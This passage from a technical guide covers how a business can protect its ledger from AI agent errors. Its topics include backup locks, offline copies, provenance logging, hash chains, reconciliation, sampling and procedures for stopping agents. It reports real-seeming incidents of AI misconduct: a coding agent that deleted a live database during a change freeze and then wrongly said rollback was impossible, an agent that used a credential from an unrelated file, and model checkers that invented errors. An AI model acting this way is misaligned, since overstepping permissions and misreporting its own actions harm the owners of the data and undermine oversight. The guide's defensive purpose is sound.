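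AWS offers a similar lock for whole stores of backups, called vaults, and charges only for the storage. For a compliance lock, the customer chooses a grace time of at least 72 hours, during which it can still remove the lock. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it. AWS warns that if a backup's retention period is set to "Always", the customer will keep it and pay for it forever. A sensible order is to test the settings in governance mode, then switch to compliance mode and use the grace time for a last check.

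Several agent errors get past even a compliance lock:

- The agent can switch off the nightly backup job. The old copies are safe, but no new ones arrive.
- The agent can change the job's settings. AWS rejects backups whose retention period falls outside the vault's limits, so a wrong setting can also mean that no copy exists.
- The agent can delete the encryption key. A locked copy that nobody can decrypt is useless, so the key needs as much protection as the copy.
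- The agent can lock the wrong things. Anyone with permission to set retention can extend it, and in compliance mode nobody can reverse the extension.

An alert when no new copy has arrived by 03:00 deals with the first two. For the other two, the distributor should not give any account the agent uses permission to manage keys or locks.

Locks also help on the day the corruption is discovered, when the firm needs to stop old backups from expiring. A legal hold, which protects a version until an authorized person removes it, would have kept the 2 March copy for as long as the investigation needed it.

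### Separate accounts and offline copies

One set of copies belongs in a different account, because a compliance lock does not stop backups from being deleted after their account is closed. When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes its backups, even those in a locked vault. Providers also cut customers off. The Stack reports that Railway, which spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, lost its service there for eight hours in May 2026. Two years earlier, Google accidentally deleted the cloud environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, which was able to use backups with another provider.

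The separation has to cover credentials as well as storage. If the production system sends its copies to the second account, it needs a credential for that account, and the agent may find it. That credential should be able to add files but not delete them. It is better for the second account to fetch the copies using a read-only credential, because the production system then has no credential for the backups. An agent that found an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS could not use it to reach them.

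Keeping backups in a separate account does not protect them from an agent with legitimate access to both accounts, such as one the firm has asked to tidy up old backups and reduce storage costs, so locks are still needed. AWS combines separate accounts with locks in its *Logically air-gapped vault*, which stores copies in accounts that AWS owns and always uses compliance mode. The customer can share the vault with other accounts, and a group of people named in advance can approve a recovery if the owning account becomes inaccessible.

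Commands sent over a network cannot reach an offline copy, such as a tape or a disk in a safe, so an agent can delete it only while it is connected. Someone has to carry and connect it, so it is usually older than the other copies, and nobody can check it without reconnecting it. For the distributor, one offline copy a month is probably enough as a fallback in case everything else fails.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends daily database dumps, files that any compatible database can load, because they are the only kind of copy that survives the deletion of a project. But its sample set-up uploads the dumps to a storage bucket inside the same project. An agent with an account-wide token could presumably reach that bucket, so the guide's other option, storing the dumps outside Railway, is safer.

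### The European rule on segregation

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 12, a firm that restores backup data using its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically segregated from the source system and protected from unauthorized access and corruption. The article also requires periodic testing and written backup policies that set a minimum backup frequency based on how critical or confidential the data is.

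Strictly, the segregation duty covers the systems a firm uses when it restores data, and the article does not require immutable copies. But a firm whose only copies are on the source system, as PocketOS's appeared to be, could hardly comply. A second account with the same provider separates the copies logically, but the firm should ask where the provider keeps the data to find out whether they are also physically separate. Some sector schemes go further. AWS notes that the US banking standard Sheltered Harbor requires vaults to be immutable as well as isolated.

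A good test of a pipe distributor's design is whether staff could restore everything if the production account and every credential stored in it were unusable. The test is drawn from DORA, which doesn't apply to the distributor.

### What each schedule costs

The distributor also has to decide how often to make copies. A full copy stands on its own, while an incremental copy holds only what has changed since the previous copy. A continuous change log records every change as it happens, which makes point-in-time recovery possible.

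Suppose a full copy of the distributor's database takes 100 GB compressed and the change log grows by 2 GB a day. Backblaze's *B2 Cloud Storage Pricing* lists a rate of $6.95 per terabyte (1,000 GB) for 30 days, with no minimum storage period.

| Schedule | Data stored | Cost per month | Most work lost in a loud failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change log, kept 35 days (also needs full copies) | 0.07 TB | $0.49 | Usually minutes |
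| Hourly full copies, kept 35 days | 84 TB | $584 | 1 hour, about 50 invoices |
| Nightly full copies, kept 35 days | 3.5 TB | $24 | 1 day, 400 invoices |
| Monthly full copies, kept 400 days | 1.3 TB | $9 | 1 month, over 8,000 invoices |

Adding a change log to the nightly copies is better than making hourly full copies, because it loses less work and costs $559 less a month. The log comfortably meets the ledger's one-hour recovery point.

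The previous section's mixed schedule of 54 nightly, weekly and monthly copies takes up 5.4 TB and costs $37.53 a month. Adding the log brings that to $38, and a second set with another provider at a similar price brings it to $76, or about $910 a year. Retyping one lost day of invoices takes 20 hours, so a year of both sets probably costs less than retyping one or two lost days. Keeping every nightly copy for 400 days would cost $278 a month for one set.

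Slower storage would cost even less, but it is hardly worth using at this size. AWS's cheapest archive class costs about $1 per terabyte per month in its Virginia region, with a minimum charge of 180 days, according to the *Amazon S3* pricing page. The oldest monthly copies would meet that minimum, and moving those ten copies there would save about $6 a month. However, a standard retrieval can take 12 hours, and the distributor wants its ledger back within eight hours.

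A customer cannot delete locked copies to save money when storage prices rise. Backblaze, for example, raised its price from $6 to $6.95 per terabyte on 1 May 2026. The customer must also keep paying for copies made by mistake until their locks expire. If a faulty job made a full copy every ten minutes for a weekend and locked each one for 400 days, the distributor would pay about $2,700 for 288 unwanted copies. A daily limit on copies or a spending alert would catch this early.

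A supplier's default schedule may be too short. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies that last 6 days, weekly copies that last 27 and monthly copies that last 89. The Dale merger came to light after just over 24 days, when every daily copy from before it would have expired. A weekly copy from before the merger would still have been available only if it had been made in the 68 hours before the merger, a chance of about 40%. Otherwise the firm would have had to use a monthly copy and re-enter up to a month more of good work. Railway's optional change log goes back roughly four weeks and would have covered the merger with less than four days to spare. The log begins with the first full copy made after the customer switches it on, so a customer who switches it on after an incident cannot use it to restore records from before the incident.

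Restoring a backup can also put other copies at risk. According to Railway's restoration guide, restoring a volume backup removes all newer backups, but Railway's *Backups* page says they stay on the previous volume. Until the supplier resolves a contradiction like this, staff should copy everything they might need to a separate place before restoring.

### Locked copies of bad data

The main limit of all these methods is that they preserve corrupted data just as they preserve good data. If the retention period is long enough, a lock guarantees that the 2 March copy still exists on 26 March, but it does not help anyone work out that this is the copy to use.

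A backup may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* lost a finished season in October 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it from the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage.

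The distributor should therefore check each copy soon after making it. A basic check confirms that the file is complete and opens, and compares each table's row count with the live database and the previous night's copy. This would catch an empty file or a missing table, but it would probably miss the merger, because a fall from 3,000 suppliers to 2,999 looks like routine cleanup.

Comparing the contents of two successive copies works better. A program can list every bank account that changed between Monday's copy and Tuesday's and check the list against the changes a person approved. On 3 March, this check would have flagged the change to the Dale account as unapproved. The comparison should run under its own read-only credential, on a machine the agent cannot reach, or the agent could break the check along with the data. A copy that passes every check may still fail to load into a working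 system, and only a test restoration can reveal that.

The results of the checks should also control when old copies expire. If the backup job starts producing empty files and nobody notices, every nightly copy in the rotation will be empty after 35 days, because each new file replaces an older, good one. If the system stops deleting old copies whenever the newest one fails a check, the good ones stay until somebody has investigated. The extra storage costs a few dollars.

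### Locked copies and the duty to erase personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in certain cases, to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay. A compliance lock prevents erasure from the locked copies. The distributor holds personal data on sole-trader customers and supplier contacts. If one of them asks for erasure in June, staff can delete the entry from the live database, but the monthly copies will contain it until as late as the following summer.

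The right to erasure does not apply to data that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation, and accounting laws commonly require firms to keep invoices for years. This exception covers much of the ledger but not a marketing list. The UK's data protection regulator accepts in its guidance that erased data may remain in backups for a time, provided that the firm puts it "beyond use" and tells the person clearly what will happen to it. Other regulators may be stricter, and nobody can shorten the lock after the grace time, so the distributor should get legal advice before it locks anything for 400 days.

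Using separate databases can also reduce the conflict between locking copies and erasing entries. If the marketing list is in a separate database from the ledger, its copies can be locked for only 35 days, so an erased entry disappears from them about five weeks later. This works for records that don't need a long history, but not for supplier bank accounts, which need the full 400 days.

Whatever the lock period, restoring a copy brings back the records of people whose data was erased after the copy was made. The distributor therefore needs a list of completed erasures so that staff can repeat them on any restored copy before anyone uses it. The list has to be stored outside the database, or the restoration would roll it back too. It should identify people only by an internal customer number, because otherwise it becomes another file of personal data.

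A firm can, in effect, erase a person's data inside a locked copy by encrypting each person's data with a separate key and destroying that person's key when erasure is required. The locked copy remains, but nobody can read that part of it. Not all regulators treat this as full erasure. The French regulator, CNIL, addressed the question for blockchains, where data also cannot be deleted, and wrote that making data practically inaccessible comes close to the effect of erasure.

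Using separate keys adds another risk, because an agent that deletes the key store makes every locked copy unreadable. Locking the keys permanently would defeat their purpose, but one compromise is to lock backups of the keys for about three weeks. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to act on a request, so a destroyed key would be gone from the backups in time, and staff would have about three weeks to notice that an agent had deleted keys it should have kept.

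## Logging changes so that they can be traced to an agent

A locked copy from 2 March preserves Dale Valves' old bank account number, but it does not show which program replaced the number or what later work relied on the new one. To find that out, staff need a provenance log, which records who or what changed which data, when, and on what instruction, along with the old and new values.

### What one entry must hold

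Suppose the merger began with an email from Dale Valve Services giving a new address. The agent looked the company up, found two similar suppliers and treated them as one. It overwrote the account number in Dale Valves' row and deleted the other row, so the log needs two entries. The first would look like this, with the account numbers shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 |
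| Time | 2 March 2026, 10:00:07.412 |
| Agent and version | Supplier agent 3.2, model version of 15 January 2026 |
| Run | 7719, step 6 |
| Acted for | Email 5502 from Dale Valve Services, giving a new address |
| Approved by | Nobody |
| Record | Supplier table, row 1187 (Dale Valves), bank account |
| Old value | Account ending 4471 |
| New value | Account ending 9026 |
| Data read | Email 5502; supplier rows 1187 and 2041 as they stood at 10:00:04 |
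| Reason given by the agent | "Duplicate of supplier 2041" |
| Linked change | Entry 48214, which deletes row 2041 |
| Handle for outside effects | None |

To reverse the change, staff write the old value back. They also need the new value, because they should first check that the row still holds it. If an accountant had corrected the account by hand on 20 March, putting back the number from 2 March would erase the correction. The entry for the deletion must contain the whole deleted row, or the distributor would have to find Dale Valve Services' details elsewhere.

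Logging the agent's version lets staff look for similar damage. Once they know that version 3.2 merged two suppliers wrongly, they can list every merge that version made and check each one. A run is one job the agent carries out from start to finish, and its number identifies all the changes made during that job.

Recording the data that the agent read helps staff tell a bad decision from bad input. It also helps them find what an error later affected. If every program logs what it reads, staff can search for later entries that used row 1187 and find the invoices that the agent posted against it and Friday's payment. They would miss the buyer who added up the purchases on a screen and asked for a discount, unless the system also logs the reports that people open.

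*The flight recorder* (ArunBlobeater, 2026) shows a log from AgentDBA, the writer's own tool, whose agent checks the health of databases. The log of one 11.2-second check has a row for each of six decisions, giving the reason and whether ordinary code (two decisions) or the model (four) made it. Each database query also has a link to the raw rows returned and to the shorter summary the model received. Keeping both would help in a case like Zhang's miscounted accounts, because a reviewer could see whether the model had ever received the right total. This check only read data, so its log has no old and new values.

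The material the agent read takes up most of the log, but storing it is cheap. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a day and each entry takes 50 KB, the log grows by 100 MB a day. At Backblaze's price, storing 400 days of entries costs about 28 cents a month.

The handle for outside effects is empty here because the merger itself changed nothing outside the firm. The entry for Friday's payment should hold the bank's reference for the transfer, which the distributor will need if it asks the bank to recall the payment. The handle for an email would be the message's identifier and the list of recipients.

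Few agent systems keep such handles. The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents, and none of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The survey attributes this gap to systems not storing a handle when they act, without which nobody can undo the effect later. The well-known benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an agent acted correctly but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action. The survey describes its counts as scoping estimates, but most of its searches targeted rollback and other neglected topics, so its method probably did not make rollback look rarer than it is.

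### Shared accounts and pooled connections

An ordinary database log would not contain most of this entry. Business software usually logs in through a service account, an account for programs rather than people. If the distributor's agent, payment run and warehouse screens all use the same account, the log records all their changes under one name. The log may also contain only the text of each command, which includes the new account number but not the old one. Code repositories have a similar weakness. Git, the most widely used version-control program, records whatever author name the computer supplies, so an agent working on a developer's laptop may save its changes under the developer's name.

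Pooled connections make it harder to identify the run that made a change. Opening a database connection takes time, so an application keeps a set of them open, assigns one to each request and then reuses it. Within an hour, the same connection might carry the agent's merger, an accountant's approval and forty stock updates.

If the distributor controls the software, it can make the agent's changes traceable with little work. It gives the agent its own database account, which separates the agent's changes from everyone else's. The program that carries out the agent's commands attaches the run number to each transaction, and a trigger (a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes) writes the old value, the new value and the run number to the log. The trigger runs in the same transaction as the change, so the database saves both the change and its log entry or neither. The agent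 should not supply the run number, because it might supply the wrong one.

### Finding the link from outside the software

A firm that cannot change its accounting software needs another way to connect a change to a run. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves a closely related problem for websites under attack, where a few malicious requests are mixed with many legitimate ones. It uses system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The log of these calls mixes the activity of all users, and ANCORA separates it in four steps.

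1. A small addition to the web framework (the general-purpose code on which the website runs) writes a marker with the request's number into the log whenever the server starts a request or switches between requests.
2. ANCORA collects the calls that belong to one request and picks out those addressed to the database. They show which connection the request used, identified by the network address and port at each end, and when it first and last used that connection.
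3. MySQL and PostgreSQL normally assign one worker process or thread to each connection, so ANCORA can look up the worker that served this one.
4. The pool lends a connection to only one request at a time, so everything the worker did between the first and last use belongs to that request. ANCORA reads the commands that the worker wrote to the database's own log during that interval.

In one test, Peng and colleagues simulated 30 users on a website for a minute during an attack. The server handled 385 requests and the database carried out 5,398 writes, two of which came from the attacker. ANCORA traced those two writes to one connection, one worker and an interval of 0.11 seconds, and flagged no others. SANARE, an earlier system that uses machine learning to match requests with their effects, flagged the same two and 13 legitimate writes. With 150 simultaneous users, an average of 99.8% of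 the database operations that ANCORA assigned to ordinary requests were assigned correctly, compared with 34% for SANARE.

ANCORA also traces files to requests by following every program that a request starts, and every program that those start in turn. In the same test, it linked a file planted by the attacker to the original request, although a separate download program had written it. The method should work equally well for an agent that edits the billing code by running scripts.

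However, ANCORA slowed responses by up to 19.8%. It stored an average of 580 KB per request, which would come to about 59 GB a day for a system that handles 100,000 requests daily. Peng and colleagues say that the method fails if a database proxy (a program that manages connections on the database's behalf) sits between the application and the database. It also doesn't cover caches or message queues.

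The markers identify web requests, and one agent run may send dozens of them, so the firm would also have to log which requests each run sent. The database setting that ANCORA relies on captures only the commands that modify data, so the old values have to come from a snapshot, and the data that the agent read may be missing. The distributor also cannot install any of this on a server that belongs to its software supplier. It should use ANCORA's approach only where it cannot log the run number directly.

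### Making alterations visible

Staff also need to know whether anyone has edited the log since the system wrote it. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the system calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, but a simpler rule can show how the chain works. The rule here multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits, starting from a fingerprint of 0. The right-hand column shows what happens if somebody later edits the first entry to say that the account still ends in 4471, as if it had never changed.

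| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account now ends in 9026 | 0 × 7 + 9026 = 9026, so 026 | 0 × 7 + 4471 = 4471, so 471 |
| 2. Agent posts an invoice for $1,840 | 26 × 7 + 1840 = 2022, so 022 | 471 × 7 + 1840 = 5137, so 137 |
| 3. Firm pays the supplier $5,215 | 22 × 7 + 5215 = 5369, so 369 | 137 × 7 + 5215 = 6174, so 174 |

If the forger changes only the entry, its stored fingerprint, 026, no longer matches, and a routine check finds the edit. A more careful forger replaces all three fingerprints, which makes the chain consistent again but changes its last fingerprint from 369 to 174. If the distributor sent 369 to its auditor on Friday evening, the auditor can see that somebody has rewritten the log. The auditor can also use that number to detect that somebody has removed the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid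 chain.

The distributor should therefore copy the latest fingerprint to locked storage regularly, perhaps every hour. A forger can still rewrite entries made since the last copy without being caught. The toy rule is also far too weak for real use, because changing the payment to $6,215 gives the same fingerprint, 369. SHA-256 produces 256-bit fingerprints and is designed to make finding such a match infeasible.

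Checking one old entry against the latest fingerprint of a chain means recalculating every fingerprint after it. A tree-based log, or Merkle tree, takes much less work. The system calculates a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one, the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, somebody who holds entry 3 and the root needs three more fingerprints to confirm that the entry is in the log: that of entry 4, the combined one for entries 1 and 2, and the combined one for entries 5 to 8. In a log of a million entries, 20 are enough. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that web browsers use to check websites' security certificates, works this way.

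At 2,000 changes a day, the distributor would have 730,000 entries after a year, and an ordinary computer can recalculate that many fingerprints in seconds. A chain is enough unless the firm wants to prove a single entry to an outsider, such as its bank, without disclosing the entries around it.

Both designs show only that nobody has altered an entry since the firm last copied the fingerprint, not that the entry was true. The agent's stated reason for the merger, "Duplicate of supplier 2041", was false when the system logged it and would still pass every check. The designs also cannot reveal a change that never reached the log, such as one an administrator made after switching off the trigger. The distributor can find such changes by checking that every row change in the database's own change log has a matching entry in the provenance log.

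### Keeping the agent out of the log

The agent should have no permission to add, edit or delete log entries. The trigger can write them under a separate account that the agent cannot use. Peng and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot easily tamper with or disable the logging, but the distributor cannot assume this because an agent may find an administrator's key. As with the backups, a second account can fetch new entries, in this case every minute, and store them under a compliance lock. An agent with an administrator's key could then falsify new entries or stop the logging, but it could destroy at most the last minute of existing entries.

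An agent can also delete log entries by honest mistake. If it is told to free disk space, it may find that the log is the largest table in the database and that hardly anybody reads it. A fixed job that the agent cannot change should therefore prune the log, and it should keep entries for as long as the copies they help to interpret are kept, which is 400 days for the ledger.

A log of old values also keeps personal data that somebody may have a right to have erased, such as a sole trader's bank account. Separate keys for each person work here as they do for locked copies, provided the distributor encrypts the values before calculating the fingerprint. The chain then still passes its checks after somebody destroys a key, because the encrypted text has not changed.

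### What the agent reports about itself

An agent's explanation of what it did cannot replace these records. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a freeze meant to prevent changes. According to Fortune, the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data manually.

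A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data or overwritten the copy that could have been used to restore it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing better now, he would have challenged the agent's claims.

The agent also wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. The database log shows which commands ran, but no log can confirm the panic. A language model writes this kind of explanation after the event, and may have no reliable record of why it acted. Staff can use the agent's account as a list of things to check. If the agent says that no copy exists, they should list the stored copies themselves and try loading one into a separate system.

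In the entry for the Dale merger, only the stated reason comes from the model. The other fields come from the database, the mail system and the program that runs the agent, so a false explanation would not affect them. The changes Replit announced after the incident, including automatic separation of development and production databases and better rollback systems, do not depend on the agent's honesty either.

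### Record-keeping duties

The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act are not yet in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Organizations that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

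The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only that month.

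Handling supplier invoices is not one of the listed uses, so the duties will probably never apply to the distributor's agent. The six-month minimum would be too short for its ledger anyway, because the relevant log entries could be deleted before the annual audit finds an error. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. This is a good reason to log who approved a change and what they saw on screen, even where no law requires it.

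In the United States, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives securities brokers and dealers two ways to keep electronic records. They can use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must include enough information to re-create the original record, which in practice means keeping the old values. Firms must keep many of these records for three years and some, including account records, for six. They also need a backup recordkeeping system or another form of redundancy.

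These duties may change. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC, the US securities regulator, is considering reforms to broker-dealer recordkeeping. The current text requires the audit trail to identify, "if applicable", the individual who created, modified or deleted a record, but it does not mention AI agents. A broker whose agents change these records should log both the agent's run and the employee responsible for it, because the name of a shared service account identifies neither.

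## Detecting corruption, stopping the agents and finding the last good copy

The provenance log has enough information to trace the Dale merger, but nobody reads its 2,000 daily entries without a reason. In March, the firm looked only after a phone call from an unpaid supplier, which came 24 days late. Checks can find errors sooner, and a firm needs several because each misses different errors. This section covers them roughly from weakest to strongest.

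### Format rules and accounting rules

A format rule tests one value by itself, such as whether an account number has the right length or an amount is a number. In one test task that Liu and colleagues describe, every visible step of the agent's work succeeded and the user received a clear success report, but the database was in the wrong state. Only a check that compared data types as well as values exposed the fault. Format rules miss any wrong value that has the right form, such as the bank account of the wrong Dale.

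Stronger rules relate values that must always agree. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction is a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. Every invoice must also point to an existing supplier. Rules can cover changes too. If the database had enforced the approval rule for bank accounts, it would have caught the merger at 10:00 on 2 March, without waiting for the next nightly copy.

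Balance rules miss errors that leave debits equal to credits, such as when the agent posts an $1,840 invoice to the wrong Dale. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. In one test set, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and a balance rule would pass all of them.

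Some models also received the result of a balance check and could revise their answer once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at detecting contradictions between the source documents. A balanced ledger is therefore weaker evidence that the records are correct if the agent revised its entries until they balanced.

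### Comparison with outside records

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same facts and explaining every difference. It is stronger than an internal rule because the agent cannot write to the bank's or supplier's books.

Not every outside record will reveal the corruption. After the payment run on Friday 6 March, the distributor's ledger showed a payment to the merged supplier, and the bank statement matched it, showing the same amount going to the account on file. Only a statement from Dale Valves would have shown that its invoices were still unpaid, and a weekly statement would have shown this by about 9 March.

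Staff should compare individual items as well as totals. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a test in which models closed a real software company's books. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' balances. At the distributor, a 1% gap could amount to 80 average invoices a month, and larger errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the total.

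Reconciliation misses errors in facts that no outsider records, such as the discount rules in the billing code, and errors that both sides share. Gaps in the outside record can also mislead the checker. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models whether cited internet standards were still in force, and gave them a record of replacements with some entries deliberately removed. Of the 24 faults affected, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when it had only the texts, but one when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to nine. A reconciliation program should therefore report "no outside record" separately from "match".

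The check also has to be independent of the agent. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes agents whose jobs include matching invoices between related companies and clearing open ledger items. If the distributor automates such work, it should use a program separate from the agent being checked, with its own credentials, and a person should approve the explanation of any difference.

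### Planted records

A planted test record, or canary, is an invented record whose correct content the firm knows. Kaya and colleagues measured damage by comparing planted rows before and after each run, so their main result did not depend on what the agent reported.

The distributor could add 30 fictitious suppliers to which it never owes money, and compare their records every hour with a list the agent cannot reach. If an agent corrupts a tenth of the table at random, the chance that it changes at least one of these records is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. But the merger touched only two rows out of 3,000, so 30 planted records would have had about a 2% chance of revealing it.

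Planting fake records can help detect a faulty agent early. For example, two fictitious suppliers with nearly identical names and different bank accounts will tend to catch an agent that merges similar names before it merges real suppliers. This only works for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and the fake records have to look ordinary to the agent.

### Sampling by people

A person who compares an entry with the original invoice can find mistakes that no rule anticipated. If a fraction p of the entries are bad and staff pick n of them at random, then

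P(at least one bad entry in the sample) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 0.1% of entries are bad and the firm wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance that a random sample of n entries contains no bad ones is about 0.999^n. For that to be at most 0.05, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995. The firm's error-rate estimate also needs about 3,000 checks. A sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a bad entry. These figures assume that reviewers recognize every bad entry they check. If they overlook half of them, they need about 6,000 checks.

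When errors are clustered, staff who check entries in groups need to check more of them. Suppose a year's ledger has 100,000 invoices, the agent posts them in runs of ten, and 100 invoices are bad. If the bad invoices are spread out, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether staff pick single invoices or whole runs. If instead the agent ruined ten whole runs, a clerk who opens 300 complete runs to save time still checks 3,000 invoices but has only a 26% chance of finding a bad one. To reach 95% this way, the clerk would have to open about 2,600 runs, or 26,000 invoices.

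Picking 3,000 single invoices at random keeps the chance of finding a bad one at 95% even when the errors are clustered. Staff should therefore check one invoice from each of many runs and, when they find a bad one, use the run number in the log to check the other nine from that run. Clustering is likely, since a few large failures caused most of the damage that Laban and colleagues measured.

Sampling is a poor way to find a single serious error, because the chance of finding one bad row equals the share of the table that staff check. A 95% chance of finding the Dale merger would have required checking 95% of the suppliers. It makes more sense to check every bank account change, as the approval rule already requires, and to sample the rest. Staff also need to take some of their sample from the invoice mailbox, because the ledger doesn't include invoices that the agent never posted.

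### Models as checkers

Some evidence supports giving those 3,000 checks to a model. *AuditCopilot* compared language models with journal-entry tests, the rules auditors use to pick out suspicious postings. The rules produced an overwhelming number of false alarms and were poor at catching subtle irregularities. The models did better on both synthetic and real ledgers.

Other results are less encouraging. In an appendix to their test of repeated document editing, Laban and colleagues compared GPT 5.4's ratings of how well edited documents preserved the originals with scores from their own parsing programs. When the documents were similar in length, the ratings explained about 22% of the variance in the programs' scores (a rank correlation of 0.474). Across the full sample, which includes easy cases such as truncated documents, they explained about 40%. Model judges tended to overrate documents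 that looked similar to the originals but contained serious errors, as silently corrupted records do.

Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 60% of them in small batches but 2.8% when it had to check 48 papers in batches of eight. In the large task, it also reported absurd errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and reasons for them. Even in the smaller tests, it missed half of the reversed claims, such as "robust" changed to "fragile". This was one run of one free-tier model, and the researchers supplied the papers as links, which the model may have failed to load.

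These results suggest using a model to choose which entries a person should check first, but not to decide that entries are correct. The distributor should give the model a few entries at a time and use an ordinary program to confirm that every value the model quotes appears in the source. The distributor can also test any reviewer, human or model, by planting 20 errors in a copy of the ledger. A reviewer who finds 12 of them probably misses about 40% of similar real errors.

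### Stopping the agent

Once a check finds a probable error, the firm should stop the damage from spreading before starting repairs. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' stored memory, found that repairing without first withdrawing the affected items took about half as long but left all of them in use during the repair.

The distributor's procedure has five steps.

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** Staff do this in the database and other systems, not by instructing the agent. In PostgreSQL, barring an account from logging in leaves its open connections working, so they must close those too. They also replace any other key that the agent could read, since the agent at PocketOS used one from an unrelated file.
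2. **Halt scheduled runs and queues.** Staff pause the queue and keep its contents, which include good invoices. Many queue systems hand out a job again if no program has confirmed finishing it, so a half-done merger could resume as soon as a copy of the agent reconnects.
3. **Stop downstream jobs.** These include the payment run, customer bills, data feeds to partners, and any other agent that reads the ledger.
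4. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone corrects anything, staff copy the database as it stands, along with the agent's memory, instructions, settings and session records. An accountant who tidies up the supplier table first makes the damage harder to count.
5. **Freeze backup deletion.** Old copies stop expiring, but the firm keeps making new ones, because they contain the good work done since the error.

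The order of the steps can change with the circumstances. On a Friday afternoon, the payment run comes first. A firm that keeps its daily copies for only six days should first stop them from being deleted. A tested script can carry out most of the steps in minutes, and its operator needs credentials that the agent has never been able to access.

### Who may order a stop, and when

Stopping the agent and closing the ledger are separate decisions, because closing the ledger disrupts work far more. Without the agent, invoices wait in a queue but people can still work, whereas closing the ledger forces buyers, accountants and warehouse staff to use paper.

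Suppose the distributor stops its agent for four hours over a false alarm. About 200 invoices wait, and the agent works through them that evening. Two people spend the four hours investigating, which costs $320 at $40 an hour. If the fault is real and the agent runs for another day, staff have 400 more entries to check, at a cost of $800. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

probability of a real fault > F / (F + H)

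where F is the cost of a false alarm and H is the harm from one more day. With these figures, the threshold is about 29%. If Friday's payment run could also lose $5,000 that the firm would never get back, H rises to $5,800 and the threshold falls to about 5%.

Suppose 30 people lose a third of their working day when the ledger is closed, at a cost of $3,200. The firm would need to be at least 80% sure of corruption before closing it to prevent the same $800 of extra checking.

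Most single alarms will be false. If a check wrongly flags 1% of good invoices, the distributor gets about four false flags a day. An agent that gets one posting in a thousand wrong makes 0.4 real errors a day, so only about one flag in eleven is real, even if the check catches every error. That chance is too low to justify stopping the agent on an ordinary day. On a Friday it exceeds the 5% threshold, but staff can take that one invoice out of the payment run instead.

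Nobody should have to work out probabilities during an incident, so the firm can turn them into written triggers.

| Signal | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| A check flags one invoice | Hold that payment | Any accountant |
| A bank account changes without approval, or a planted record changes | Stop the agent and hold the payment run | Automatic alarm |
| Staff confirm the same mistake twice in a week | Stop the agent and hold the payment run | Any accountant, buyer or IT technician |
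| Confirmed errors are spreading into other people's work | Close the ledger | Finance director or a named deputy |

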